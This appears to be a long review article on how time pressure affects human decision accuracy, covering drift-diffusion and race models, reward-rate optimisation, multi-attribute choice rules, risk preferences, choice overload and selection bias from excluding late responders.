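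Pew's comparison suggests that adding options may delay the point at which extra time starts to improve the odds of a correct answer, without changing how fast the odds improve after that. In an experiment by Pachella and Pew, four lights could come on in any combination, which made 15 possible signals, and people pressed the matching keys together. Pew compared these results with data from tasks with two and four options. The odds improved at similar rates in all of them, and the two-option and 15-option tasks differed mainly in when the improvement began. Pew found the match curious and thought it might be a coincidence, because the people in these tasks also differed in ability and practice. He called for an experiment that varied these factors together.

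People's expectations also affect how much accuracy they lose when they hurry. Schach, Gottwald and Braun (2018, *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory*) had ten people reach for one of four overlapping targets. They were generally less precise when they had less time to plan, but when some targets were more likely than others, they reached for the likely ones more precisely. Someone who checks refunds in a hurry may likewise do well on the usual cases and poorly on the rare ones, though a reaching task is only weak evidence for that.

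### Guessing or partial evidence?

A hurried person who gets 80% of answers right may be using less evidence on every trial, or may be answering 60% of trials carefully and correctly and guessing on the rest, getting half of those right. The remedies differ. If the person is sometimes guessing, an employer could look for guesses among the fastest decisions and have someone recheck them. If haste makes every decision a little less careful, no group of decisions stands out for rechecking.

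Ollman (1966), in *Fast guesses in choice reaction time*, proposed that people mix guesses with careful answers and respond to time pressure by guessing more often. The careful answers always take the same time on average. Yellott, in *Correction for guessing in choice reaction time* (1967), developed a way to estimate that time from a single session. Guesses are equally likely to be right or wrong, so subtracting the wrong answers from the right ones cancels them out:

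careful time = (Pc × Tc − Pe × Te) / (Pc − Pe)

Pc and Pe are the proportions of correct and wrong answers, and Tc and Te are their average times. If the person who scores 80% averages 320 milliseconds for correct answers and 200 for wrong ones, the careful answers take (256 − 40) / 0.6, or 360 milliseconds.

Yellott's later experiments, in *Correction for fast guessing and the speed-accuracy tradeoff in choice reaction time* (1971), supported the model. Across three experiments, the estimated time for careful answers barely changed while accuracy ranged from chance to nearly perfect. But Heitz points out that telling colours apart may have been so easy that people could meet the deadlines only by guessing. Swensson and Edwards had also used easy signals, for which careful answers took only 15 to 70 milliseconds longer than guesses. Seven of their eight participants mostly either guessed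 or answered carefully.

Swensson then made the choice harder. He showed seven men a tilted rectangle that was almost square and asked which way its longer sides ran. All seven learned to guess when speed paid well. Some pressed the same key every time, some alternated keys, and some gave the previous trial's correct answer. These guesses took about 200 milliseconds, and careful answers eventually took 135 to 210 milliseconds longer.

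After Swensson removed every answer faster than 250 milliseconds, most of the men still got about 10% of the rest wrong, compared with only 1% or 2% without time pressure. Guessing alone could explain this only if many guesses took longer than 250 milliseconds, yet the obvious, mechanical guesses almost never did. In two further experiments with five of the men, Swensson varied the rewards more widely or stopped charging for the first 250 or 300 milliseconds. Even without the fast guesses, accuracy rose with response time for four of the five. The other man didn't change his pace even when errors became very expensive.

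Swensson's curves also help explain why guessing was so common. Accuracy rose above chance only 80 to 100 milliseconds after people could detect the rectangle and press a key. Anyone who answers during that interval takes longer than someone who guesses at once but is no more accurate, so guessing at once is the better choice. Mild time pressure may therefore make people decide slightly less carefully, while severe pressure makes them stop using the evidence.

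Other experiments also suggest that guessing isn't the whole explanation. Applying Yellott's formula to Link and Tindall's averages for the easiest pair gives times for careful answers of about 197 milliseconds under the short deadline, 335 under the longer one and 438 without a deadline. Ollman's model requires these times to be equal. It also predicts that errors will be faster than correct answers, which was true under the 460-millisecond deadline but not for the hardest pair without a deadline. Reed (1973) used a response signal to prevent early guesses and found that accuracy still rose with time. Heitz concludes that guessing can't explain the tradeoff on its own, although it clearly explains part of it.

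### Decisions longer than half a second

Because the experimenters set the time pressure and kept the difficulty fixed, these studies show that haste itself causes errors, and that each extra moment usually prevents fewer errors than the one before. But the decisions took about half a second or less. Participants had practiced for thousands of trials, which is different from having an expert's knowledge of what to look for. The stakes were limited, though sometimes large for the participants. In one of Swensson's conditions, an error could cost $10, while the participant earned an average of $2.25 an hour.

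The evidence in these tasks was also available almost at once, but the refund worker has to find it. The record of an earlier refund may be on another page that takes three seconds to open and read. Two more seconds might make no difference, while four could prevent the error. In longer decisions, accuracy may therefore rise in steps with time, and how much haste reduces it depends partly on which checks a person chooses to skip.

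## Mathematical models of speed, accuracy and number of options

Experiments that force people to hurry show how much accuracy they lose, but not how fast they should go. The best speed also depends on the penalty for an error, the wait between decisions and how quickly evidence builds up. A model of the decision process lets researchers combine these quantities in one calculation. The most widely used, the drift-diffusion model, grew out of a statistical test from the Second World War.

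### Wald's sequential test

Suppose a factory inspector has to decide whether a metal part is sound or defective using only an unreliable gauge. The gauge reads "pass" on 80% of tries with a sound part and 20% of tries with a defective one. Half the parts are defective. If the inspector takes five readings of every part and goes with the majority, 5.8% of decisions will be wrong.

The inspector could instead stop as soon as the numbers of passes and fails differ by two. The error rate is almost the same, 5.9%, but the average number of readings falls from five to 2.9. About two-thirds of the parts need only two readings, and the inspector takes more only when the first two disagree.

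A sound part is four times as likely as a defective one to produce a pass, so each pass multiplies the odds that the part is sound by four, and each fail divides them by four. A lead of two passes gives odds of 16 to 1, so the inspector is wrong one time in 17. Waiting for a lead of three raises the odds to 64 to 1 and cuts the error rate to 1.5%, but takes an average of 4.8 readings.

This procedure is the sequential probability ratio test. Barnard and Wald developed the theory independently, according to *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006). Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other method with the same error rates needs fewer readings on average. The proof assumes that each reading provides fresh evidence. If a scratch makes the gauge misread a particular part every time, further readings only make the inspector more confident in the wrong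 answer.

### The drift-diffusion model

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each pass then adds a fixed amount to a running total and each fail subtracts the same amount, so the total tends to climb for a sound part and sink for a defective one, with many reversals on the way. If the readings become weaker and more frequent, the total eventually moves continuously. In the drift-diffusion model, it starts at zero and changes over each short interval dt by:

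dx = A dt + c dW

Here, x is the balance of evidence between the two options and A is the drift, or the average rate at which x moves towards the correct answer. The second term is random noise of size c. The person chooses one option when x reaches the threshold z and the other when it reaches −z. Two formulas follow:

error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2Az/c²))

mean decision time = (z/A) × tanh(Az/c²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so with a high threshold the decision time is close to z/A, the distance to the threshold divided by the drift.

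If A and c both equal 1, in arbitrary units of time, a person with a threshold z of 2 makes 1.8% errors and takes 1.93 units on average. Lowering z to 1 cuts the time to 0.76 units and raises the error rate to 11.9%. Raising z from 2 to 3 adds 1.06 units and prevents only about 1.6 errors per hundred decisions. The logarithm of the odds of a correct answer is 2Az/c², which increases linearly with the threshold and, except at very low thresholds, almost linearly with average time. Pew had found roughly that pattern in his replotted data.

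The model also predicts more errors when people can't choose when to stop. Someone who must always answer after exactly 1.93 units, and picks whichever option is ahead, will make 8.2% errors. Someone who stops when the evidence is sufficient will make 1.8% errors with the same average time, because they decide clear cases early and have more time for confusing ones. This favours a quota over a fixed time for each case. A deadline falls between the two, because people can answer before it arrives.

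In its simplest form, the model predicts that errors take as long as correct answers, which is often false. Researchers therefore use an extended version in which the drift and the starting point vary from trial to trial. When the drift varies, most errors come from trials with weak evidence, which are also slow. When the starting point varies, many errors come from trials that began near the wrong threshold, and these are fast. The extended model can therefore produce both patterns that Heitz described.

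Drift that varies between trials can also explain why accuracy levels off below 100%. On a few trials the drift favors the wrong answer, and waiting longer doesn't help. If the average drift is twice its standard deviation, this happens on 2.3% of trials, so the error rate can't fall below that.

### What an error costs

To say which threshold is best, we have to specify what the person is trying to achieve. One common choice is the reward rate, the number of correct answers per unit of time:

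reward rate = (1 − error rate) / (decision time + time between decisions)

The time between decisions includes sensing, moving and waiting for the next case. In the table, this time is one unit, and A and c still equal 1. The last column shows the net reward per unit of time if each correct answer earns one point and each error loses nine.

| Threshold z | Errors | Decision time | Correct answers per unit of time | Net points if an error costs nine |
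|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | −4.00 |
| 0.5 | 26.9% | 0.23 | 0.59 | −1.37 |
| 1 | 11.9% | 0.76 | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 2.99 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

If the only penalty for an error is the missed reward, a threshold of 0.5 yields 0.59 correct answers per unit of time and a threshold of 2 yields only 0.34. The best threshold is about 0.4, which gives 31% wrong answers. If an error loses nine points, the best threshold is about 2, and someone who used 0.5 would do better not to answer at all. The ideal decision then takes more than twelve times as long, even though the person, the task and the evidence are the same. The best speed therefore depends on the penalty for errors, which an employer in effect sets at zero by counting only completed cases.

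The best threshold also rises with the time between decisions, because each wrong answer wastes a longer wait. When that wait increases from one unit to ten, the best threshold rises from 0.4 to about 1.45 and the ideal error rate falls to 5%, even with no other penalty for errors.

The threshold that maximises reward rate is highest when the evidence is of intermediate strength. A low threshold is enough when the evidence is very strong, and when there is no evidence at all, waiting gains nothing, so the best policy is to guess immediately. Bogacz and colleagues calculated that, for any strength of evidence, the decision time of someone who maximises reward rate should never exceed about 20% of the interval between decisions. This person should take longest to decide on tasks where they make errors about 18% of the time.

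A fixed evidence threshold is best when all cases are equally hard. When difficulty varies, a person who has spent a long time on a case can infer that it is probably one of the hard ones, and may do better to settle for less evidence. *Time-varying decision boundaries* (2017) suggests that in many published experiments the ideal threshold would have fallen so little that researchers could hardly have detected the change.

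### Expecting most items to be sound

The inspector's parts were sound or defective with equal probability, but in most factories nearly all parts are sound. Someone who knows this has evidence before taking any reading. In the model, it moves the starting point towards the more likely answer by:

x₀ = (c²/2A) × ln(p/(1 − p))

Here, p is the probability that a part is sound. If 99% of parts are sound, and A and c equal 1, the starting point is 2.30. With thresholds at 2 and −2, this is already past the threshold for accepting, so the inspector would approve every part without looking. That is reasonable if the goal is overall accuracy, since only 1% of the decisions would be wrong.

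If a stricter inspector sets the thresholds at 2.5 and −2.5, the starting point of 2.30 is 0.2 away from accepting and 4.8 away from rejecting. The inspector is wrong on 0.7% of all parts, the same as with a starting point of zero, and the average decision takes 0.21 units instead of 2.47. However, the inspector now accepts 67% of the defective parts, compared with 0.7% when starting from zero. The overall error rate stays low despite these missed defects because only one part in a hundred is defective.

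That may be acceptable for paper clips, but not for brake parts. When missing a defect is much worse than discarding a sound part, the inspector should raise the threshold for accepting. Requiring 99.9% certainty that a part is sound raises this threshold to 3.45. The inspector then accepts about 10% of the defective parts, and the average decision takes 1.19 units, more than five times as long. Even an ideal inspector therefore needs much more time to catch rare faults, and expecting parts to be sound saves time on ordinary parts but makes faults easier to miss.

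Edwards published the formula for the starting point in 1965. Link later proposed that people should move the starting point only half as far, which gives the fewest errors for a fixed threshold. Bogacz and colleagues compared both proposals with estimates from three experiments, and Edwards's formula fitted better. The shift is larger when evidence is weak, because c²/2A grows as the drift falls, so a person with a poor view of the part should rely more on what parts are usually like.

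### More than two options

The drift-diffusion model keeps a single balance of evidence between two options. With more options, a simple alternative is a race in which each option has its own running total, and the first total to reach a threshold h determines the choice. In *Hick's Law in a Stochastic Race Model with Speed–Accuracy Tradeoff*, Usher, Olami and McClelland (2002) worked out how often the correct option wins. Its total rises at an average rate of 1, while the totals for the wrong options have no drift and move only because of noise. A wrong option can still win if its noise happens to carry it to the threshold first. With n options, the probability of a correct choice is approximately:

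accuracy ≈ [erf(√(h/2))]^(n − 1)

The error function, erf, is a standard function in statistics that rises from 0 towards 1 as h increases. The bracketed term is roughly the chance that the correct option beats one particular rival, and it is raised to the power n − 1 because the correct option has to beat all n − 1 rivals.

| Options | Accuracy with h fixed at 4.4 | Threshold h = 2.4 + 2 log₂(n) | Accuracy with that threshold |
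|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 4.4 | 96% |
| 4 | 90% | 6.4 | 97% |
| 8 | 77% | 8.4 | 97% |
| 10 | 72% | 9.0 | 98% |

Someone who keeps the same threshold when the number of options increases from two to ten will therefore see their error rate rise from 4% to 28%, even though the evidence for the correct option is just as strong. To prevent this, they have to require more evidence before choosing. The chance of choosing any given wrong option falls roughly exponentially as the threshold rises, so a modest rise can offset a large increase in the number of wrong options. Usher and colleagues showed that accuracy stays nearly constant if the threshold grows with the logarithm of the number of options.

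The average decision time in this race is about equal to h, so under their rule each doubling of the options adds two units of time. This is the Hick–Hyman law for equally likely options. It requires only noisy evidence and a person who tries to stay equally accurate, not a fixed rate of information processing. Hick's procedure fits the assumption of equal accuracy well, because he had people practise with each number of lamps until they completed a block without errors, and then took his data from the next block.

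The race model may also explain why practice and compatibility flatten the slope. If the correct option's total rose twice as fast, a person could reach the same accuracy with half the threshold, in a quarter of the time. The extra time for each doubling of the options would also fall to a quarter. This explanation holds only if practice and compatibility do strengthen the evidence, which the derivation doesn't test.

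Usher and colleagues note that the logarithm is only an approximation and that they ignored similarity between options. If two options resemble each other, evidence for the correct one also adds to the other's total. With two options, the race also takes longer than the drift-diffusion model to reach the same accuracy, because it adds up the evidence for each option separately instead of tracking the difference. But Usher and McClelland had earlier simulated races in which the totals suppressed each other or leaked away, and these also produced a logarithmic curve.

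The fixed-threshold column is more relevant to someone under time pressure. If a manager adds options without allowing more time, people cannot raise their threshold, and the model predicts more errors. The number of extra errors depends on how much the options differ, so the 28% figure applies only to ten options that all differ equally from one another.

### Do people choose the best threshold?

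In *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?*, Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2010) tested predictions of reward rate theory by paying people one cent for each correct answer in blocks of fixed duration, so slower decisions left time for fewer trials. Twenty people judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right, and another sixty judged whether asterisks filled more or less than half of a grid. The pause before the next trial lasted half a second, one second or two seconds. In a further condition, it lasted half a second after a correct answer and two seconds after an error.

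People were slower and more accurate when the pause was longer, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts, less intuitively, that they would choose the same threshold whether the two-second pause followed every answer or only the wrong ones, but on average they didn't. In most conditions they also set their thresholds too high, giving up money to be more accurate than the payments justified.

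The 30% to 50% of participants who earned the most did match the predictions. This is weaker support than it seems, because people with near-optimal thresholds tend to earn more, so choosing the top earners partly selects for the predicted result. The match does show that many people can find a nearly ideal threshold within one session. Early in the grid experiment, a few participants instead held down a key for whole blocks, answering instantly and getting about half the trials right, until the researchers made everyone release the keys between trials.

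Simen, Contreras and colleagues (2009) also varied the pause between trials in *Reward rate optimization in two-alternative decision making*. According to *Optimal or not; depends on the task*, their participants came close to the best threshold when the pause was long, but were still too cautious on average. *Optimal or not* also reports an experiment with longer delays after errors, which make caution more rewarding, and its participants were optimal on average. People may adapt well when the task is set up suitably, or they may have a cautious habit that happened to suit this task.

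One possible reason for the caution is that people dislike being wrong. Bogacz and colleagues cite experiments by Maddox and Bohil in which people compromised between reward and accuracy even when told to maximise reward. Laboratory feedback may encourage this, since it often shows people whether they were right more clearly than how much they are earning.

When the best threshold is unknown, setting it too high is also safer than setting it too low. In the example where errors carry no penalty, the best threshold is about 0.4. A threshold of 0.7 yields 0.56 correct answers per unit of time, and a threshold of 0.1 yields 0.54. The difference is much larger when errors are heavily penalized. If each error loses nine points, raising the threshold from 2 to 3 reduces the net reward from 0.28 to 0.24, while lowering it from 2 to 1 results in a net loss.

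Inexperience probably contributes as well. In a 1989 experiment by Myung and Busemeyer, people saw the results of one medical test after another until they chose a diagnosis, with explicit costs for both tests and errors. Their thresholds came close to the best value, but only after hundreds of trials. In *Acquisition of decision making criteria*, Balci, Simen and colleagues (2011) note that earlier reports of poor tradeoffs came from single sessions, and conclude that people eventually favour reward rate over accuracy. Deciding slowly at first may even be worthwhile. In *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* (2023), rats gave up some immediate reward by responding at speeds that helped them learn faster, and came close to maximising total reward over the whole learning period.

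*Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants had 600 steps to use in each block. Waiting for more evidence used up steps, correct answers earned coins, and errors lost participants either coins or more steps. Participants adjusted their decision rules as these rewards and penalties changed. Many other experiments simply ask for both speed and accuracy, so there is no way to determine which threshold would have been best.

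Workers seldom know the consequences of an error as precisely as these participants did, and may not learn about an error for weeks, so they would have much less opportunity to correct a threshold that was too low or too high. The bias towards caution found in the laboratory may not carry over to a workplace where people notice delays immediately but errors only later.

### Does haste change only the threshold?

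All these calculations assume that a person who hurries lowers the threshold and the drift stays the same. If so, a manager could measure someone's speed and accuracy at one pace and calculate the error rate at another. If hurrying also makes the evidence worse, for example because people attend less carefully, the calculation will underestimate the error rate.

Some evidence supports the simpler assumption. Bogacz, Hu and colleagues fitted the model separately to each pause length in the dots experiment and found no reliable difference in the strength of the evidence relative to the noise. But they didn't tell anyone to hurry, and with twenty participants they could have missed a small change.

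Brain imaging studies suggest the same. In *The neural basis of the speed–accuracy tradeoff*, Bogacz, Wagenmakers and colleagues review three studies in which people were told to be either fast or accurate. Instructions to be fast increased activity in areas that help prepare and select actions, but none of the studies found a change in the areas that process sensory signals. The increase suggests that hurried people may begin closer to the threshold instead of lowering it. In most models the two changes have the same effect on behaviour, because only the distance from start to threshold matters. However, this kind of imaging can't follow individual neurons as evidence accumulates, so it is weak evidence that signal quality stays exactly the same.

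Experiments with incentives show that the drift isn't fixed for a given person and task. In *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control* (2021), larger penalties raised people's thresholds, while larger rewards lowered them and increased the drift. In an eye-movement task in *Reward Pays the Cost of Noise Reduction in Motor and Cognitive Control* (2015), 39 people could earn up to 50 pence on a trial. With the highest reward, they began to move their eyes after 271 milliseconds, compared with 281 for no reward, and distracting objects drew their gaze less often. A change of threshold alone can't explain why they were faster and more accurate.

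These two experiments varied rewards, not haste, so they don't show that hurrying weakens the evidence. But they do mean that researchers who use payoffs to make people hurry may change more than the threshold. In the worked example, lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 raises the error rate from 1.8% to 11.9%. If haste also reduced the drift by a fifth, the error rate would be 16.8%, and decisions would take slightly longer than the manager had calculated.

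## Laboratory studies of complex judgments under time limits

In the drift-diffusion model, evidence arrives in a steady stream, and a hurried person can only stop collecting it sooner. Someone choosing an apartment, a gamble or a job candidate also decides what to look at. They can read everything about one apartment before turning to the next, or compare all the rents and ignore everything else about the apartments. A time limit can therefore change which facts people use as well as how many.

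### Rules for combining attributes

Suppose someone has to choose one of three apartments. Each has a score from 0 to 10 on four attributes, with higher scores for lower rent and a shorter commute. The percentages show how much each attribute matters to this person.

| Apartment | Rent (40%) | Commute (30%) | Size (20%) | Quiet (10%) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 5.0 |
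| B | 7 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 6.6 |
| C | 9 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6.4 |

Three sensible rules lead to three different choices from the same facts. With a weighted sum, the person multiplies each score by its importance, adds the results and chooses B, because its good commute makes up for its noise. With a lexicographic rule, the person compares the most important attribute first, so they choose C for its rent and consider the commute only if two rents are tied. Adding the scores without weights favours A, with 25 points against 24 for B and 23 for C.

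Tversky proposed another rule, elimination by aspects, in 1972. It starts with the most important attribute, discards every option that scores below a cutoff on it, and repeats this with the next attribute until one option is left. With a cutoff of 5, it discards A for its rent and C for its size, which leaves B.

Researchers often use the weighted sum to decide which choice counts as correct. Accuracy is therefore less certain here than in experiments with lines, where one line really is longer. A person who gives rent more than its assigned weight isn't making an error by choosing C.

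### When a simple rule beats a thorough one

The weighted sum requires all twelve scores, while the most-important-attribute-first rule usually requires three. Suppose the person already knows the weights but has time to read only four scores, and the apartments appear in random order. Someone who works out one weighted sum at a time will finish only one apartment and have to take it. It will be worth 6.0 on average, the same as a random pick. Someone who reads the rents first will choose C, worth 6.4. With time for eight scores, someone using weighted sums could compare two apartments and would get 6.5 on average, slightly better than the simple rule.

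Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) tested this idea by computer simulation in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, a report with the same title as their 1988 article. They broke ten decision rules into elementary steps, such as reading a value, comparing two values or multiplying. They applied the rules to thousands of random problems with two, five or eight options and as many attributes. Without a time limit, the weighted sum averaged 160 steps and the most-important-attribute-first rule averaged 60.

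Time limits of 150, 100 or 50 steps stopped some rules before they finished. The weighted sum then selected the best option so far, while the two rules that eliminate options selected one at random from those remaining. The table shows the results for problems in which the attributes differed widely in importance. A score of 100% means the choices were as good as those of an uninterrupted weighted sum, and 0% means they were no better than random.

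| Rule | 150 steps | 100 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 91% | 80% | 28% |
| Unweighted sum | 66% | 65% | 55% |
| Most important attribute first | 90% | 90% | 59% |
| Elimination by aspects | 76% | 73% | 65% |

A weighted sum for eight options with eight attributes takes about 400 steps, so a limit of 50 is enough to evaluate roughly one option. Within that limit, the simple rules could at least partly examine more of the options. But no one shortcut was always best. When the attributes were similar in importance, the unweighted sum scored 72% at 50 steps, while the most-important-attribute-first rule scored 47%.

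The simulation treats every step as equally long, which Payne and colleagues call an oversimplification. The weighted sum is also at a disadvantage because it evaluates one option at a time. A person could instead add up weighted scores one attribute at a time, beginning with the most important, and would then have a rough ranking of every option whenever time ran out. The results therefore support looking at every option early, as much as using a simpler rule, when time is short.

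### What people look at when time is short

To see whether people adapt in this way, Payne and colleagues developed Mouselab, a computer program that records which pieces of information a person looks at, in what order, and for how long. Each piece is hidden in a box on the screen, which opens when the person moves the cursor into it and closes when the cursor leaves.

Sixteen students chose among sets of four gambles, each with four possible payoffs of up to $9.99. The boxes contained the payoffs and their probabilities, which served as the weights. Each student saw 20 sets, once with no limit and once with a 15-second limit, and could win money on one of their choices. Students in a pilot study had taken about 50 seconds without a limit. In a second experiment, ten other students had a 25-second limit. The table compares each group's results with and without a limit. Accuracy uses the same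 scale as the simulation.

| | No limit → 15 seconds | No limit → 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened per choice | 35.0 → 16.7 | 37.3 → 23.2 |
| Seconds per look | 0.67 → 0.49 | 0.65 → 0.56 |
| Share of time on the likeliest outcome | 37% → 40% | 31% → 33% |
| Accuracy, first half of session | 63% → 33% | 52% → 32% |
| Accuracy, second half of session | 61% → 63% | 46% → 58% |

The students worked faster, but under the 15-second limit this cut the time per look by only about a quarter. They saved most of the time by opening fewer boxes. They also spent slightly more of their time on the most important information, although the change under the 25-second limit could have been due to chance.

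There was also some sign that students changed strategy when they had only 15 seconds. They spread their time less evenly across the attributes and moved slightly more often between options on the same attribute, although the second change fell just short of statistical significance. Neither change appeared with 25 seconds. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first try to work faster, then look at less information, and change strategy only when the limit is severe.

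This order is plausible, but the evidence for it is a comparison of two small groups. Maule and two colleagues found in 2000 that people who sped up more tended to filter information less, which suggests that people differ in which response they prefer. The type of gamble also affected how students compared options more than the time limit did. When one outcome was much more likely than the rest, students compared options attribute by attribute far more often, with or without a limit.

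The time limits made students much less accurate in the first half of each session but had no such effect in the second, so about twenty choices were enough for students to adapt. However, Payne and colleagues measured accuracy by the average payoff of the chosen gamble, so a student who preferred a safer gamble with a lower average would count as inaccurate. Even with unlimited time, students achieved only about half to two-thirds of the possible gain over random choice, which left less room for the time limits to reduce their accuracy.

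Rieskamp and Hoffrage (2008), in *Inferences under time pressure*, asked people to make inferences from information they looked up on a computer. Some had a time limit for each choice, while others could take longer but lost opportunities by doing so. The rule of considering the most important attribute first best predicted people's answers under high pressure of either kind, while a weighted sum of all the information best predicted them under low pressure.

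A time limit may force people to use the simple rule, because they can't weigh four attributes if they have time to read only one. The experiments with lost opportunities partly rule this out, because people could have kept reading if they accepted the loss. A good fit doesn't prove that people followed the rule, since different rules often pick the same option. Pachur (2022) adds that people rely more on rules of this kind when they have to do a second task at the same time, so competing demands on attention can have an effect similar to a deadline.

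People don't always adapt well when delay reduces their earnings. In *When time is money*, participants who were supposed to emphasise accuracy earned less on average than those who were supposed to save effort, because they lost more by taking longer than they gained by choosing better. The accuracy group resembles the cautious participants in the reward-rate experiments.

Most of these participants were students choosing among gambles or imaginary apartments. In *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, Maule and Summers (2016) instead asked 220 experienced professionals, mostly managers and directors, to describe a hurried decision they had recently made. The professionals reported six ways of adapting to time pressure. Some thought it had made their decision worse, and others thought it had helped. Their accounts suggest that the list of adaptations found in laboratory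 studies is incomplete, but memories of a single decision can't show how it would have turned out with more time.

### Negative information and risk

People under time pressure also seem to concentrate on negative information and neglect positive information, as Wright found in *The Harassed Decision Maker* (1974). If the apartment hunter did this, one serious fault could rule out an apartment that was otherwise the best.

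In *The effect of time pressure on risky choice behavior*, Ben Zur and Breznitz (1981) found a similar pattern with gambles. Thirty-six people chose between pairs of gambles with the same average payoff but different amounts to win and lose. They had 8, 16 or 32 seconds to choose and could look up each amount and probability in any order. With 8 seconds, they spent more time on possible losses and chose less risky gambles. With 32 seconds, they preferred to look at possible gains.

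By contrast, Svenson, Edland and Slovic reported in 1990 that hurried people favoured positive information. Maule and Summers explain the conflict by arguing that people under time pressure keep the information that matters most to the decision, which is negative in some tasks and positive in others.

The evidence on risk is just as mixed. *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* (Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, 2024) combined 213 results from 83 papers with more than 65,000 participants. Time pressure increased people's preference for risk in 38.5% of the results and reduced it in 61.5%. Part of the difference comes from study design, because studies that compare a time limit with no limit find more risk-taking than studies that compare a short limit with a long one. Consumer Researcher's summary of the meta-analysis suggests that people rely more on negative information when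 a limit gets tighter.

People also took fewer risks under time pressure when they read the odds instead of learning them by experience, and when they made discrete choices instead of rating their attitude to risk. Ben Zur and Breznitz's experiment had all of these features, so its finding that people became more cautious is less surprising and harder to generalise. In *Tempus Fugit*, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann found that time pressure did not change attitudes to risk when people could only gain money, but made them more cautious when they could only lose it.

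Some apparent changes in attitude under time pressure may only reflect less consistent choices. For example, a person might normally accept 90% of low-risk gambles and 10% of high-risk ones. If haste turned a third of these choices into coin flips, the rates would become 77% and 23%. The person would seem more cautious about low-risk gambles and more reckless about high-risk ones, even though their attitude to risk had not changed.

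Dror, Busemeyer and Basola (1999), in *Decision making under time pressure*, found this kind of crossover. Their participants became more conservative at low levels of risk and more willing to gamble at high ones, which matched the prediction of a model related to the drift-diffusion model. Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021), in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, therefore separate changes in preference from changes in consistency and strategy. Researchers who use only low-risk gambles could mistake one of these changes for another.

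Wording can matter more when people have very little time. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, tracked people's eye movements while they chose between a guaranteed amount and a gamble. In one problem, participants started with 60 yuan and could take a guaranteed 15 or gamble on a 25% chance of keeping everything. The screen described the guaranteed option as either "Keep 15 yuan" or "Lose 45 yuan", which both leave the participant with 15 yuan.

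People tend to take the certain option when the wording presents it as a gain and to gamble when the wording presents it as a loss. A one-second limit strengthened this tendency, and people looked at the options less often and for less time. But the analysis of the first experiment included only 26 people. Svenson and Benson also found the opposite in 1993, when time pressure weakened the effect of wording. One second may leave little time to read anything except the word "keep" or "lose", so the result may not hold for longer limits.

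### Do more options make hurried choices worse?

Researchers disagree about whether having many options generally causes problems. The dispute began with a study by Iyengar and Lepper (2000). The Psychologist, a British magazine, reports that 30% of the people offered six jams in the study bought one, compared with 3% of those offered 24. Psychologists call this kind of effect choice overload.

Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The effect of offering more options was almost zero on average, but it varied widely between experiments. In some, a larger selection put people off, and in others it made choosing easier or more satisfying. The researchers looked for a condition that always produced overload but didn't find one.

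Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman published a critical comment in the same issue of the journal, and five years later they published their own analysis of 99 results from 7,202 people, *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (2015). It found that overload was more likely when the set of options was complex, the task was difficult, people were unsure of their preferences, or they mainly wanted to save effort. Once the analysis accounted for these conditions, the overall effect was significant. The two findings are compatible because harm under some conditions and benefits under others can average to zero.

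*Overchoice and motivation* (2023), a chapter on an open educational site, places time limits under task difficulty in this scheme. That category also covers factors such as having to justify a decision, so the 2015 result doesn't estimate the effect of time pressure alone. Inbar and colleagues (2011) propose one way time pressure could matter. People believe that a quick choice is a bad choice, so when they have a large set and little time, they feel rushed and may regret even a good choice.

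This regret also shows why the overload studies provide little evidence about accuracy. Chernev and colleagues compared measures of satisfaction or confidence, regret, putting off the choice, and switching to another option. A person can feel dissatisfied with the best apartment on the list or pleased with the worst. The step-limited simulation is more informative about errors because the weighted sum needs far more steps as the list grows, so a fixed limit cuts it off earlier.

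### People who miss the deadline

All time-limit experiments have to deal with people who answer too late. Excluding them for not following instructions can create an effect where none exists. In the best-known case, Rand and colleagues reported in 2012 that people cooperated more when they had to decide quickly, which suggested that people are naturally generous and act selfishly only after thinking.

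Other researchers failed to find the effect. According to *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects*, Tinghög and colleagues (2013) argued that the original studies had excluded about half of the participants for missing the time limit. Randomly assigned groups start out similar, but they don't stay similar if researchers remove the slow people from only one of them.

Suppose quick deciders give away $6 of $10, slow deciders give away $4, and a time limit does not change how much anyone gives. Researchers randomly assign 100 people to a tight limit and 100 to no limit, with equal numbers of quick and slow deciders in each group.

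| | Tight limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average gift, everyone included | $5 | $5 |
| Average gift, late responders excluded | $6 | $5 |

In the second row, people under the time limit give a dollar more because the limit leaves only the quick deciders, who were more generous to begin with. Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017) repeated the cooperation experiment in many laboratories and analysed the results with and without the participants who had missed the time constraints. Hurried people gave more only when those participants were left out, which points to selection rather than an effect of haste.

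Keeping everyone in the analysis removes this bias, but it measures the effect of imposing a limit, which is smaller than the effect of deciding quickly if many people ignore the limit. If haste raised gifts by $2 but only half the group hurried, the average would rise by only $1. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing a limit that nearly everyone can meet. Payne and colleagues avoided it by making their boxes stop opening after 15 seconds but still requiring students to choose, so slow readers stayed in the results.

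Late answers may also be concentrated among particular people. Maule and Summers describe a 1990 experiment in which a subgroup of participants accounted for every missed deadline, so excluding late answers would have removed much of the data from one kind of person. Gong and colleagues excluded four of their thirty participants because of poor eye-tracker calibration or too many missed trials. That loss is much smaller, but it may not have been random.

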